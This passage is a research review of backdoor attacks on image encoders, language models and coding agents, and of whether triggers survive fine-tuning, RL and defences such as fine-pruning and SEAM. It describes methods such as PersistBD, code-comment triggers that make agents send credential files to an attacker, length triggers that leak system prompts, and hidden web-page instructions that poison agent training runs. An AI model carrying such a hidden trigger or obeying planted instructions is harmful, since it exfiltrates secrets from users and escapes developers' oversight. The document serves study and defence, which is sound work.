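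Their own attack, Poison-then-Hide, does not rely on that assumption and is designed for users who retrain every layer of an image encoder. The attacker first simulates this retraining by fine-tuning several copies of a clean encoder on data resembling the user's. The attacker then finds a faint trigger pattern that produces the target class in all the fine-tuned copies but not in the original model. Next, the attacker trains the encoder to perform its expected task and respond to the trigger, while keeping its weights close to the original. Finally, the attacker suppresses the response to the trigger so that it appears only after someone fine-tunes the released model.

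Using several simulated students guards against a trigger that suits only one. The attack was unreliable with a single simulated student, and most of the benefit of adding more came from the first five. The quality of the simulation also mattered. In a test on pictures of house numbers, the ASR in the user's model was 50.8% with five reasonably trained students and 25.8% with five that the attacker had stopped training early.

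Jin and colleagues show mathematically how an error in the simulation can grow. Let $d_T$ be the distance between the weights of the real and simulated students after *T* steps, and let ρ be the largest difference between their training gradients. If *s* limits how quickly the real gradient changes as the weights move, and η is the learning rate, then

$$d_T\le(1+\eta s)^T d_0+\frac{\rho}{s}\Big((1+\eta s)^T-1\Big)$$

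Suppose the two students start from the same weights, so $d_0=0$, and η*s* is 0.01 and ρ/*s* is 0.1. The distance between them is then at most 0.17 after 100 steps and at most 14.4 after 500. The trigger is certain to work if the simulated student favours the target class by a margin too wide for a difference of this size to overturn. Real training paths may stay much closer together than this worst case. Jin and colleagues base their claim that fine-tuning activates the backdoor on their experiments, and don't offer the formula as an explanation for it.

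### What the attacker still has to know

In Jin and colleagues' threat model, the attacker has no access to the user's data or training, but must anticipate the kind of task and the meaning of the target class, and collect some labelled examples. They give the example of an attacker who expects hospitals to build pneumonia detectors and obtains chest X-rays from a public source.

The attacker needs less data than the user. When the attacker had 3,000 pictures of house numbers, about 0.5% as many as the user, the attack success rate (ASR) was 55.3%. With 73,000 pictures it was 51.8%, so collecting more did not help.

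The main experiments start from encoders trained on pictures of everyday objects. The user fine-tunes them for one of three tasks: reading house numbers, recognising scenes in aerial pictures, or finding tumours in pictures of tissue. In the first set of tests, the attacker and the user have different samples from the same collection. In the second set, the collections or their sources differ. For aerial scenes, the attacker prepares with the RESISC collection and the user fine-tunes on UC Merced, both of which contain the target class, "parking lot". For tissue, the data come from Camelyon17, which covers several hospitals, and the trigger has to produce the target class, "no tumour", on pictures from a hospital that the user's training data leaves out.

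The next table gives results for the second set of tests with ResNet-50, a common image network. "Latent" is Yao and colleagues' attack. The user retrained every layer in all cases.

| Attack | UC Merced: ASR | UC Merced: flip rate | Camelyon17: ASR | Camelyon17: flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide | 94.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% | 71.8% |
| FAB | 25.3% | 17.9% | 87.8% | 58.3% |
| Hibernated | 19.0% | 12.3% | 88.3% | 63.3% |
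| Latent | 5.4% | 0.1% | 57.0% | 1.9% |

The advantage of Poison-then-Hide depends heavily on the task. It was far ahead of the other attacks on aerial scenes. Its lead on tissue pictures was smaller, and the attack success rates varied so much between runs that their margins of error overlap. Jin and colleagues also found near-ties when the attacker's and user's pictures came from the same collection. On house numbers, the success rate was 54.1% for Poison-then-Hide, 53.8% for Hibernated and 52.3% for FAB. On tissue with ResNet-50, all three scored between 97% and 98%.

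The flip rate also depends on the network. When the user started from CLIP instead of ResNet-50, the flip rate on UC Merced was 48.9% for Poison-then-Hide and below 1% for FAB, Hibernated and Latent. Jin and colleagues suggest that clean fine-tuning changes CLIP's representations more than ResNet-50's. They ran the rival attacks themselves and had to move FAB from language models to image encoders, so its results are weak evidence of how it performs on the models it was designed for.

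Part of the attack's success seems to come from teaching the encoder the user's expected task before release. Jin and colleagues saved versions of the poisoned encoder at different stages and then fine-tuned each one. Versions that had learned the clean task better tended to keep a higher ASR, with a correlation of 0.54. They attribute this to the backdoor using the same features as the clean task, which the user's training should preserve. But learning the clean task did not guarantee a high ASR. Hibernated also gave the encoder good accuracy on aerial scenes, but its ASR stayed below 20%. Fixed patterns of noise or waves also failed as triggers after fine-tuning, even in encoders that had learned the clean task.

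An attacker's preparation can be specific to one style of picture. In a further test, the attacker prepared an encoder for photographs of house numbers, with the digit 2 as the target. Students fine-tuned on house numbers had a flip rate of 45.2% on house numbers but 1.1% on handwritten digits. When the user fine-tuned the encoder on handwritten digits instead, the flip rate was 0.04% and accuracy was 99.4%. The attacker had correctly predicted the task, the number of labels and the meaning of each label, but not the style of the pictures.

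The attack can also fail if the user's data includes clean, correctly labeled copies of the pictures the attacker poisoned, because training on them directly contradicts the backdoor. In this experiment, the flip rate was 99.6% when the user's data included none of these pictures, 6.4% when it included three-quarters of them, and zero when it included all of them. An attacker who takes examples from a popular public dataset runs this risk, because the user may download the same one.

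### ASR can hide a failed attack

The ASR of 57.0% does not by itself show that Latent partly succeeded on Camelyon17, because Jin and colleagues compute it over all the test pictures, including those that already belong to the target class. The definition used so far leaves those pictures out.

Suppose 50 of 100 tissue pictures show no tumour, and a perfectly accurate classifier is unaffected by the trigger. It labels those 50 pictures "no tumour" with or without the trigger, so its ASR is 50% even though the attack has done nothing. A second classifier that is also unaffected by the trigger, but misses seven of the tumours, has an ASR of 57%.

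The flip rate avoids both errors because it counts only changed answers on tumour pictures. For Latent, the answer changed on 1.9% of those pictures.

The distortion is smaller when there are more labels. UC Merced has 21 classes, so if they are equally common, a perfect classifier that ignores the trigger has an ASR of about 5%. Latent's ASR of 5.4% there is close to what we would expect without a backdoor. Successful attacks also score lower when measured by flip rate. Poison-then-Hide's ASR of 91.9% on Camelyon17 becomes a flip rate of 71.8%. ASRs from two-label and many-label tasks are therefore comparable only if they exclude pictures that already belong to the target class.

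### The user will keep the architecture

The attacks described so far all put the backdoor in weights that the user can change. An attacker can instead put it in the architecture, the code that defines the model's layers. Users often copy this code from a public project, and fine-tuning doesn't change it.

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes a network with a second route from the input picture to a late part of the network. A fixed calculation on this route outputs almost nothing for ordinary pictures and very large numbers when the trigger is present. Those numbers overwhelm what the normal layers compute. The route has no trainable weights, so the user's training can't switch it off directly.

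If the calculation often responded to clean pictures, it would cause errors, and the other layers could still learn to cancel its output during training. It must therefore stay silent on clean data, like the silent neurons of the previous section, but weight decay can't shrink it because it has no weights.

To test whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning, Bober-Irizar and colleagues played both an attacker who publishes a classifier of German road signs and a user who fine-tunes it on a much smaller set of Belgian ones. They used ten kinds of German sign that have Belgian equivalents. For comparison, they also tested a BadNets backdoor and a "handcrafted" backdoor, which an attacker makes by changing a finished model's weights by hand. An attack succeeded if it caused wrong answers of any kind.

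The BadNets backdoor faded gradually as the user trained on Belgian signs. The handcrafted one disappeared after a single pass over the data. The architectural backdoor kept working throughout, although accuracy on triggered signs occasionally jumped. Bober-Irizar and colleagues attribute the jumps to changes in which label the overwhelmed network produced. If it gives every triggered sign the same label, it will be right about the signs that really have that label.

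The architectural backdoor survived even when the user discarded all the attacker's weights and retrained the network from random ones. In a test with the faces of 12 celebrities, the trigger reduced accuracy to that of random guessing, about an eighth of the accuracy on clean faces. BadNets and handcrafted backdoors had no effect after the same retraining because the weights that contained them were gone.

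In return, the attacker gives up control over which output the trigger produces. In one retrained face model, every triggered picture was identified as Will Smith because of how that training run ended. Another run could produce someone else. Bober-Irizar and colleagues think an architecture that treats its outputs unequally might allow a targeted attack, but they didn't build one. Even then, the attacker wouldn't know which output the user will assign to which person.

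An automatic search for architectures with a backdoor also found some that responded slightly to the trigger. Fine-tuning removed the response within a few passes over the data, except when the trigger used values that no normal picture contains. A durable architectural backdoor seems to need a direct route that is deliberately built in and has no trainable weights. Anyone who reads the program carefully can see such a route, and it disappears if the user loads the weights into a standard version of the same network.

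### How much control each attack recovers

The architectural backdoor restores the most control over whether the trigger has an effect, because it survives any training of the weights, but it restores no control over which answer the model gives. Poison-then-Hide restores both kinds of control in some image tasks, provided the attacker has predicted the task, the target class and roughly what the images will look like. This may be realistic for an attacker targeting a particular industry, but it severely limits one who hopes to compromise whoever downloads the model.

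P-Trojan recovers nearly complete control in its own tests, and the attacker can choose the output in advance because the student still generates text. Those tests used models with at most 1.5 billion weights and users who mostly continued to train on the poisoned task. Layerwise poisoning recovers a moderate amount of control when the user trains aggressively on familiar data, while the penalty on conflicting gradients recovers little under the same conditions. FAB and Hibernated come close to Poison-then-Hide on some tasks and fail on others.

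| Method | Guess about the user | What breaks it | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | A clean training step will not oppose the backdoor | A much higher learning rate or different data | 18.0% success on short reviews, against 12.0% without the penalty |
| P-Trojan | Clean training will support the backdoor | Letting the poisoned task decline | ASR of 100% after two rounds, but 67% when the second round contained no film reviews |
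| Layerwise poisoning | Early layers will change least | Unfamiliar data | 56.5% success on short reviews, against 12.0% for ordinary poisoning |
| Hibernated and FAB | Fine-tuning will resemble what the attacker prepared for | A large change of task or pictures | Flip rates of 63.3% and 58.3% on tissue, but 12.3% and 17.9% on aerial scenes |
| Poison-then-Hide | Simulated students will resemble the real one | A different task or picture style, or correctly labelled copies of the poisoned pictures | Flip rate of 87.5% on aerial scenes, but 0.04% after a move from house numbers to handwriting |
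| Architectural backdoor | The user will keep the architecture | A standard implementation of the network | Survival after a move from German to Belgian signs and after retraining from scratch, without a choice of output |

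## Do triggers survive the way language models are adapted today?

A developer who turns a published language model into a product usually trains it in several stages, and a trigger has to survive all of them. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) often comes first, followed by reinforcement learning (RL). Some developers also add safety training to discourage harmful answers.

### Safety training and poisoned text

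The best-known early evidence concerns safety training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in language models, including one that made a model write code with security flaws when the trigger was present. They then tried to remove the behaviour with ordinary fine-tuning, RL and adversarial training, which uses inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour, but these had little or no effect. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites this failure as a reason to develop other defences.

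The reinforcement learning in *Sleeper Agents* rewarded answers that a second model, trained on human preferences, scored as helpful, honest and harmless. Zhan and colleagues recount that the code backdoor stayed active throughout, and that in one configuration the model inserted flaws slightly more often afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues discussed random variation and the model's improved ability as possible explanations for the increase.

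An attacker can also poison a model earlier, during pre-training, when it first learns from a huge collection of text. Zhan and colleagues cite *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2025), by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, as an example of poisoning that can survive later training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by Souly, Rando and colleagues, reports that a small number of poisoned documents is enough to plant a backdoor. But in that paper, as in other earlier studies, further training on clean data reduced attack success. The evidence up to 2025 was therefore mixed, and little of it concerned a developer who teaches a poisoned model a new job.

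### From a poisoned model to a coding agent

Zhan and colleagues studied that case in October 2026. They turned three open Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights, into agents that repair software. Such an agent reads a description of a fault, opens files and runs commands until it has a fix. The trigger was a code comment, either in the task description or in something the agent read while working. The target output was a command that sends a file of credentials to the attacker's server.

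The attacker trained the models on pairs of examples showing the same moment in a task. One example included the trigger and the malicious command, while the other left out the trigger and showed the agent's normal next step. The models could therefore learn to react to the trigger without becoming malicious in general. After this training, each of the three models issued the command on all 100 triggered prompts in the main test.

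The researchers then acted as the developer. They gave each model 3,000 SFT updates on 5,000 successful task runs, followed by 150 steps of RL on 1,600 other tasks. The attacker's data, the SFT data and the test prompts came from different software tasks, though some tasks may have shared a code repository.

Each test prompt was an unfinished task run containing the trigger, and the model produced one response. A response counted as a success only if it called the command-line tool with the right command, file and address. The main test placed the trigger at a random point in the run, while a second test placed it at the first possible point, when the agent had little history. The next table also includes PersistBD, a version of the backdoor that the attacker strengthens before release.

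| Model | Backdoor | Random position: after SFT | After RL | First position: after SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | Ordinary | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| | PersistBD | 21% | 22% | 1% | 1% |
| 7 billion weights | Ordinary | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| | PersistBD | 74% | 76% | 34% | 42% |
| 30 billion weights | Ordinary | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |
| | PersistBD | 37% | 36% | 34% | 33% |

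In the main test, SFT lowered the ordinary backdoor's success rate by between 80 and 93 points, and RL then changed it by at most one point. The rate went up and down between measurements during SFT, so a developer who stopped a little earlier or later could have ended with a somewhat different figure.

The middle-sized model kept the most, and the largest kept about as little as the smallest, so size does not explain which model kept the most. The comparison also does not separate the effect of size from that of design, because the 30-billion-weight model belongs to a later generation than the other two.

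### What the poisoning cost the model

The large model's results call for further caution because the attack made the model much less useful. Zhan and colleagues tested the 30-billion-weight model on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems. It solved 101 before the attack and 20 after the attacker planted the ordinary backdoor. The developer's training did not reverse the drop, as the model solved 16 after SFT and 14 after RL.

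A developer who compared the poisoned copy's scores with those published for the original would probably have rejected the copy. A developer who missed the problem at first would still have had little reason to deploy an agent that did not improve with training. The figures for this model therefore show what happened to the trigger in an agent that developers would be unlikely to ship.

The smaller models don't have this problem because they had no comparable ability to lose. The clean 7-billion-weight model initially solved none of the problems. The poisoned version solved 13 at release and 27 after the developer's training, so the developer would have seen steady improvement. The poisoned model's final score of 9% is still low for a coding agent.

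### Why RL may leave the trigger alone

The RL method in these experiments, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model try each task several times and compares the attempts with one another. If attempt *i* earns the reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. Training makes the model's choices in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and its choices in the others less likely.

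In Zhan and colleagues' version, an attempt earned 1 for resolving the fault, a partial score for a fix that resembled the correct one, and 0 for no fix. Suppose four attempts earn 1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the advantages are about 1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1. The model becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the first attempt.

The malicious command plays no part in this calculation, because the developer's tasks contained no trigger and the agent practically never issued the command without one. At every tested stage of RL, it issued the command on none of the 100 clean prompts. RL can't reward or penalize an action that never occurs in any attempt, so it can only affect the command indirectly, by changing weights that are also used for ordinary work.

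A trigger in the training tasks would not necessarily help the developer either. The reward depends on the fix, so an attempt that leaks the credentials and then fixes the fault earns the same reward of 1 as one that only fixes the fault. If the leaking attempts happened to produce better fixes, RL would make leaking more likely.

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a customer-service agent whose SFT data had included 5% poisoned examples and trained it with GRPO on 200 clean shopping tasks. The reward was 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. After three passes, the agent completed 45.3% of test tasks, up from 35.4%, while its ASR fell only from 99.7% to 99.6%. They similarly argue that rewarding only outcomes does not discourage a hidden action that still lets the agent finish the task.

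But the lack of a signal can't fully explain the difference between the two stages in Zhan and colleagues' pipeline. Their SFT data contained no trigger and no penalty for the malicious command, yet SFT still removed most of the backdoor.

RL may have left the backdoor alone partly because it left the whole model nearly unchanged. RL had a twentieth as many updates as SFT, and its peak learning rate was a hundredth of the SFT rate. If each update moved the weights in proportion to the learning rate, all the RL updates together would have moved them about one two-thousandth as far as the SFT updates did. The ordinary 7-billion-weight agent solved 20 of the 300 problems before RL and 27 after it, a difference small enough to be chance.

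Boisvert and colleagues' result is better evidence that RL can improve a model and leave its backdoor intact, since their agent improved by about ten points. However, they did no clean SFT between the poisoning and the RL, so the backdoor was still at almost full strength when RL began. RL might affect a weakened backdoor differently.

The kind of training example may also matter. SFT makes a model imitate task runs from elsewhere, including steps it would rarely have taken itself. RL selects among behaviors the model already shows, which may require smaller changes. None of these experiments separates the possible causes, and Zhan and colleagues leave the mechanism unresolved. Their results after 150 steps also can't be assumed to hold for the large-scale RL behind a commercial model such as Cursor's Composer 2.

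### Strengthening the backdoor before release

PersistBD targets the two properties that Zhan and colleagues linked to survival, a backdoor's strength and its compatibility with clean training. The attacker takes a backdoored model and trains a small LoRA addition to make the target output more certain when the trigger is present, align the direction of clean training with the backdoor, and preserve the model's ordinary behaviour. The attacker then merges the addition into the weights, so the developer receives a single model that looks normal.

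The attacker can't measure the direction of the developer's training, and uses 1,200 clean task runs from the same field as a substitute.

| Model | Strength before PersistBD | After | Compatibility before PersistBD | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 9.5 | 11.5 | −0.121 | +0.001 |
| 7 billion weights | 10.9 | 14.3 | −0.079 | +0.016 |
| 30 billion weights | 10.0 | 16.1 | −0.135 | +0.024 |

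Strength is on a logarithmic scale, so the rise from 10.9 to 14.3 means the backdoor loss of the 7-billion-weight model fell by a factor of about 30. Compatibility changed from negative to positive in all three models, which means that on the attacker's substitute data, a first small step of clean training would now strengthen the backdoor instead of weakening it.

The developer's actual training still weakened the backdoor. The final success rates in the main test were 22%, 76% and 36%, three to nearly five times those of the ordinary backdoor but well below 100%. A positive value at release describes one small step on the attacker's data, whereas the developer takes thousands of steps on other data. Strength and compatibility at release also didn't predict how the three models would rank after SFT. The largest model had the strongest and most compatible backdoor at release, but its success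 rate after SFT was about half that of the 7-billion-weight model.

When the researchers left out any one of the three aims, the 7-billion-weight backdoor did worse after SFT than the ordinary one. Without the aim of greater strength, the ASR fell to 5%. Leaving out either of the other two made the released model issue the malicious command on clean prompts, 99% of them in one case and 87% in the other. SFT then reduced the ASR to zero within the first pass over its data. One plausible reason is that a model that misbehaves without a trigger also misbehaves on the developer's own data, so the clean examples directly contradicted the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues note that these two versions also had negative compatibility, so they cannot attribute the failure to either cause.

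The full method introduces two faults that don't show up in the final scores. Before the developer's training, the strengthened 7-billion-weight model issued the malicious command on 5% of clean prompts, and it solved 1.0% of the software problems, compared with 4.3% for the ordinary poisoned version. Both faults disappeared during the developer's training, and the two versions finished with equal scores. But a developer who watched the agent run before training it might have noticed it trying to send credentials to an unknown address.

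An attacker can combine PersistBD with P-Trojan's method of choosing the trigger. In a test on the earlier, overlapping split of the data, the success rate after SFT was 52% with P-Trojan's trigger alone, 80% with PersistBD alone and 100% with both. The researchers have not repeated this test on the stricter split.

### Agents that kept nearly all of their backdoor

Triggers can survive at much higher rates without any special preparation. Boisvert and colleagues poisoned agents of 3 to 8 billion weights to leak private information about their users, then fine-tuned them on thousands of clean examples. They used τ-Bench, in which an agent serves customers using tools, and WebArena, in which it completes tasks on websites. After the fine-tuning, the attack success rate was still above 90% on τ-Bench and at 100% on WebArena.

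In the τ-Bench test, the attacker planted the backdoor with shopping tasks, and the developer even switched the agent to airline tasks, fine-tuning it on clean data made up of 70 recorded airline runs and 930 to 4,930 general examples of tool use. Task success rose at first, so a developer would have thought the fine-tuning was working.

For WebArena, the developer used the attacker's data source with every malicious example removed. Clean copies of the poisoned pictures had destroyed Jin and colleagues' image backdoor, but the same idea failed here. The way the attacker built the poison may explain why. Each poisoned example copied a clean one but added a trigger and changed the action, and the clean original stayed in the data. The model had therefore already learned to behave well on the originals, so seeing them again taught it nothing new about what to do when the trigger appears.

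Heavy poisoning may have helped these backdoors survive. Poisoned examples equalled 50% of the clean data for the τ-Bench model and 25% for the WebArena model. But half of Zhan and colleagues' examples contained the trigger, so the share of poisoned examples alone can't explain the gap between over 90% and 20%.

The two groups also measured different things. Boisvert and colleagues counted the share of whole tasks in which the agent performed the malicious action at some point, while Zhan and colleagues scored a single response. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of obeying the trigger at each step, independently, and meets it at ten steps of a task. It will obey at least once in

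$$1-0.8^{10}\approx 89\%$$

of tasks. The real number of opportunities per task is unknown, and the amount of clean training differed as well, so this doesn't reconcile the two results. It does mean that nobody should read 20% and 90% as measurements on one scale.

Boisvert and colleagues also describe how an attacker could regain some influence over the developer's training. Developers often let a capable agent work on real websites, then train a cheaper model on its recorded runs. An attacker who controls some of those pages can hide instructions in them, and if the agent follows them, its bad behaviour enters the training data. In their tests, poisoned runs made up 5% of the τ-Bench data and 2.3% of the WebArena data. When the trained agents met the same hidden instructions, they followed them in 100% of τ-Bench tasks and about 92% of WebArena tasks, up from 17% and 41% without this training.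 The researchers did not combine this attack with a poisoned starting model, but an attacker who had published one could in principle use such pages to maintain its trigger.

### A trigger that ordinary use can supply

A trigger can be something other than text, such as the length of the input, which Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used in *MetaBackdoor*. Language models need to track the position of each word, and training can link that information to a hidden behaviour. In their test of later fine-tuning, the behaviour was to reveal the system prompt, the private instructions a developer gives a model for every conversation.

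They planted the backdoor using programming questions, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic. When the input was long enough, the model still revealed its instructions about 40% of the time instead of giving a topic. Its accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, against 91.68% for a model that started without the backdoor, so the developer would not have noticed a problem. This is a single test with one pair of tasks, and the attacker supplied poisoned training data instead of publishing weights. It is still relevant here because it also examines whether a backdoor survives later fine-tuning.

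Some of a developer's clean examples will probably be long enough to act as triggers, and their correct answers can weaken a backdoor based on length. A rare comment does not have this weakness. In a separate test, Wen and colleagues mixed 100 such long, clean examples into the poisoned data. The success rate of a backdoor that required one exact length fell from 97% to 78%, while one that worked at any length above a threshold still succeeded 95% of the time. Clean examples like these may account for some of the decline to 40%, though the researchers did not check this.

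The attacker may not have to present the trigger at all. In another experiment, before any further fine-tuning, a simulated user chatted with a poisoned model until the conversation grew long. In 24 of the 32 longest conversations, the model produced a tool call containing the conversation's history. A backdoor that survives only partly is more useful to the attacker if every long conversation gives it another chance to activate.

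In November 2026, Microsoft researchers reported a different method, called Lazarus, that needs no retraining (Help Net Security, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, 2026). They changed fewer than ten rarely active neurons so that these detect a trigger and make the agent issue an attacker's command. Microsoft has not seen criminals use the method.

By the reasoning about silent neurons, clean fine-tuning might barely affect such a change. But neurons that respond rarely still receive some gradient, and training could alter other layers that the command depends on. Help Net Security reports no success rate after further training, so its article doesn't establish whether the change survives. An attacker with access to a company's own models might not need it to survive, because they could make the change after the last training step. The article notes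 that a compromised account or storage system could give that access.

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a second Microsoft publication from that month, discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned model files can make coding agents run malicious code. Both publications treat the supply of training data and weights as a practical security problem for companies that use agents.

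### How much 100 prompts can show

Each success rate in Zhan and colleagues' main table is based on 100 prompts, so a single prompt changes the rate by one percentage point. The 95% confidence intervals in the table below, calculated for this report with Wilson's formula, show roughly which true rates are compatible with each count.

| Result | Successes in 100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, ordinary, random position, after RL | 20 | 13% to 29% |
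| 7 billion weights, ordinary, first position, after RL | 2 | 1% to 7% |
| 30 billion weights, ordinary, first position, before RL | 6 | 3% to 12% |
| 30 billion weights, ordinary, first position, after RL | 12 | 7% to 20% |

The intervals for the rise from 6% to 12% overlap widely, but that doesn't prove that nothing changed, particularly since the researchers used the same prompts both times. A better test would count the individual prompts whose result changed. If the six original successes remained and six new ones joined them, chance would produce such a one-sided change about 3% of the time. If one success disappeared and seven appeared, the figure would be 7%. The published results don't include these counts. The main table also contains twelve comparisons before and after RL, so one or two are likely to look striking by chance.

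A larger increase appeared on the earlier split of the data. With the trigger in the first position, the success rate of the ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-weight model rose from 51% to 70% during RL. The choice of prompts is unlikely to explain a 19-point increase, but this was a single training run, and the same model stayed at 2% on the stricter split.

A count of zero also leaves room for a working backdoor. If the true rate were 3%, a test with 100 independent prompts would find no successes about once in 20 tries:

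$$0.97^{100}\approx 0.048$$

The smallest model responded to the trigger on 0% of prompts when the trigger was in the first position and on 7% when it appeared at a random point. The 0% doesn't establish that the trigger was completely ineffective in the first position.

The effect of position on the 7-billion-weight model, 20% against 2%, is too large to be explained by chance in sampling the prompts. But the same position isn't always better. On the earlier split, the same kind of backdoor did better in the first position after SFT, 51% against 40%. An attacker can put a comment in a file but can't decide when the agent will open it, and apparently can't predict which moment would be best.

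All these intervals account only for the choice of prompts. The result could vary as much if the developer repeated the training with the examples in a different order.

### What a success rate of 7% is worth

A trigger that works 7% of the time sounds nearly harmless, but an attacker may get to try it often. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

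$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Final result | Success per attempt | At least one success in 20 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, ordinary, first position | 2% | 33% | 149 |
| 3 billion weights, ordinary, random position | 7% | 77% | 42 |
| 7 billion weights, ordinary, random position | 20% | 99% | 14 |
| 7 billion weights, PersistBD, random position | 76% | Over 99.9% | 3 |

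With 7 successes in 100, the true rate could plausibly be from 3.4% to 13.7%, which puts the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts between 50% and 95%. For an attacker after credentials, one success may be enough. A coding agent that reads hundreds of files a day could quickly give the attacker 20 attempts if many of those files contain the attacker's comment.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that repeated attempts are independent. Zhan and colleagues had the model pick its most probable next word every time, so the same prompt should always give the same response. Their 7% is therefore the share of situations in which the trigger works. An attacker who presents the trigger 20 times in exactly the same situation would still have a 7% chance of success, not 77%.

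Real attempts will usually fall between these extremes. Twenty comments in one repository might lead to only four kinds of situation, and all attempts of the same kind would succeed or fail together. The chance of at least one success would then be about 25%. Repetition would help more if the agent chose its words with some randomness, and the chance would be closer to 77% if the attacker spread the trigger over unrelated projects. More attempts also give the developer more chances to notice the comment or a failed command.

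### One student or many

An attacker who publishes a teacher also wants to know how many students will inherit the backdoor, which can't be worked out from a success rate per input. Suppose 1,000 companies each build an agent from one poisoned teacher, and the agents' average ASR is 7%. The trigger might work on every agent in 7% of situations, or it might always work on 70 agents and never on the other 930.

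Although the average is the same in both cases, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts against each company would expect to compromise about 770 companies in the first case and 70 in the second. Repeating the attempt helps only in the first case, so in the second the attacker would do better to try each company once. A company that knew the trigger could also judge its own student much more easily in the second case, because a few triggered inputs would reveal an infection.

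To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to train many students from the same teacher, with different data and training choices, and report how the success rate varies. Zhan and colleagues give one developer's pipeline for each released model in their main results. Boisvert and colleagues ran two or three trials of each experiment, and Wen and colleagues describe one change of task. These studies measure how often a trigger works in particular students, but the share of students in which it works at all remains unmeasured.

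## What can the user do to remove an inherited trigger?

A company that downloads a teacher model usually doesn't know whether it contains a trigger or what the trigger looks like. The company can choose its training to guard against one, but it won't see whether that worked, because accuracy on clean photographs doesn't reveal a backdoor. So it has to rely on experiments in which researchers planted the backdoor themselves and could measure how much of it remained.

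### Retraining more layers at a higher rate

The simplest defence is to do more of the training the company had already planned. Extending it to every layer disabled Yao and colleagues' face trigger. Sha, He and colleagues argued in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* that fine-tuning is often a good enough defence by itself. They also proposed "super-fine-tuning", which raises and lowers the learning rate during training, much like the schedule that Li and colleagues tested.

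Fine-tuning every layer takes computing time and enough data to avoid overfitting. How well it works depends on the attack, which the user doesn't know. In Wei and colleagues' comparison, the same fine-tuning left one trigger working 1.5% of the time and another 96%. Poison-then-Hide keeps a backdoor dormant until someone fine-tunes the model, so this defence activates the trigger.

### Deleting silent neurons first

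Clean fine-tuning can't change the weights of a neuron that no clean input activates. Liu and colleagues therefore proposed deleting such neurons before fine-tuning. Their procedure, fine-pruning, has four steps:

1. Run clean inputs through the model and record the average activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Delete neurons one by one, starting with the least active, and measure accuracy on clean inputs along the way.
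3. Stop when accuracy has dropped by a chosen amount.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

The first neurons to go respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so deleting them changes nothing. Next come neurons that only the trigger activates, and the backdoor fails. After that, the user starts to delete neurons that clean inputs need. In Liu and colleagues' three networks, the backdoor failed once 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had gone, while accuracy was still close to its original level. A real user can't see that point and has to continue until accuracy falls. When the researchers stopped at a drop of about 4%, pruning alone had these effects:

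| Task | Attack success before pruning | After pruning, without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 99% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 13% |
| Road signs | 98% | 35% |

Pruning takes little compute because the user only has to run the model. But an attacker who expects it can make the trigger work through the same neurons as clean inputs, so that deleting them damages the model too. The final round of fine-tuning is meant to counter such triggers. Pruning and fine-tuning together weakened or removed every backdoor in the study. In the best case, they cut the attack's success rate to 0% and lowered accuracy by only 0.4%. The user in those tests had clean data for the task the model had already learned, but a company that adapts a model from recognizing celebrities to recognizing its own staff does not have that data.

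### Forgetting the task and relearning it

*Selective Amnesia* (2022) describes a more drastic method called SEAM. The user first fine-tunes the model on clean inputs with random labels, so a photograph of an accountant might be labeled with the director's name. This makes the model forget its normal task and, if the method works, the backdoor as well. The user then trains the model on the correct labels. It relearns the task quickly because it still has many of the features it needs, and the clean data contains nothing that would restore the backdoor.

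The toy classifier with the score *z* = *c* + *wt* shows how SEAM can fail. Clean photographs give *w* no gradient, whatever their labels. The random labels disrupt *c*, the correct labels restore it, and *w* stays at 5 throughout. SEAM can therefore only remove a trigger that depends on weights the ordinary task also uses. Triggers in deep networks often do, at least partly, because the response to the trigger has to pass through layers that clean inputs also use. The model may also lose some accuracy, because a small set of clean data may not restore everything it has forgotten.

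### What the cleaning leaves behind

A backdoor can remain even when its success rate is near zero. When weight decay reduced *w* from 5 to 1.84 in the toy classifier, the patched photograph scored −0.16 and the trigger stopped working. But the patch still added 1.84 points, so raising *w* by just over 0.16 would make the trigger work again. In a classifier that never had the backdoor, *w* would be 0 and would have to rise by more than 2.

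Zhu and colleagues found similar traces of backdoors in deep networks. They briefly fine-tuned models that three recent defences had cleaned, using data with a few poisoned examples. The attack success rate climbed above 80% in most cases, while the same fine-tuning had little effect on models that had never contained a backdoor. They tested newer methods than fine-pruning or SEAM, but argue that the problem is general because most defences are judged only by the model's outputs.

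An attacker who only publishes a teacher can't add poisoned examples to the user's later data, so for this attacker the test mainly measures how much of the backdoor remains. But Zhu and colleagues also point to a version of the attack that needs only queries to the finished model. The attacker uses the model's answers to find small changes to individual inputs that set off the remaining backdoor. Anyone who can query the live system can do this.

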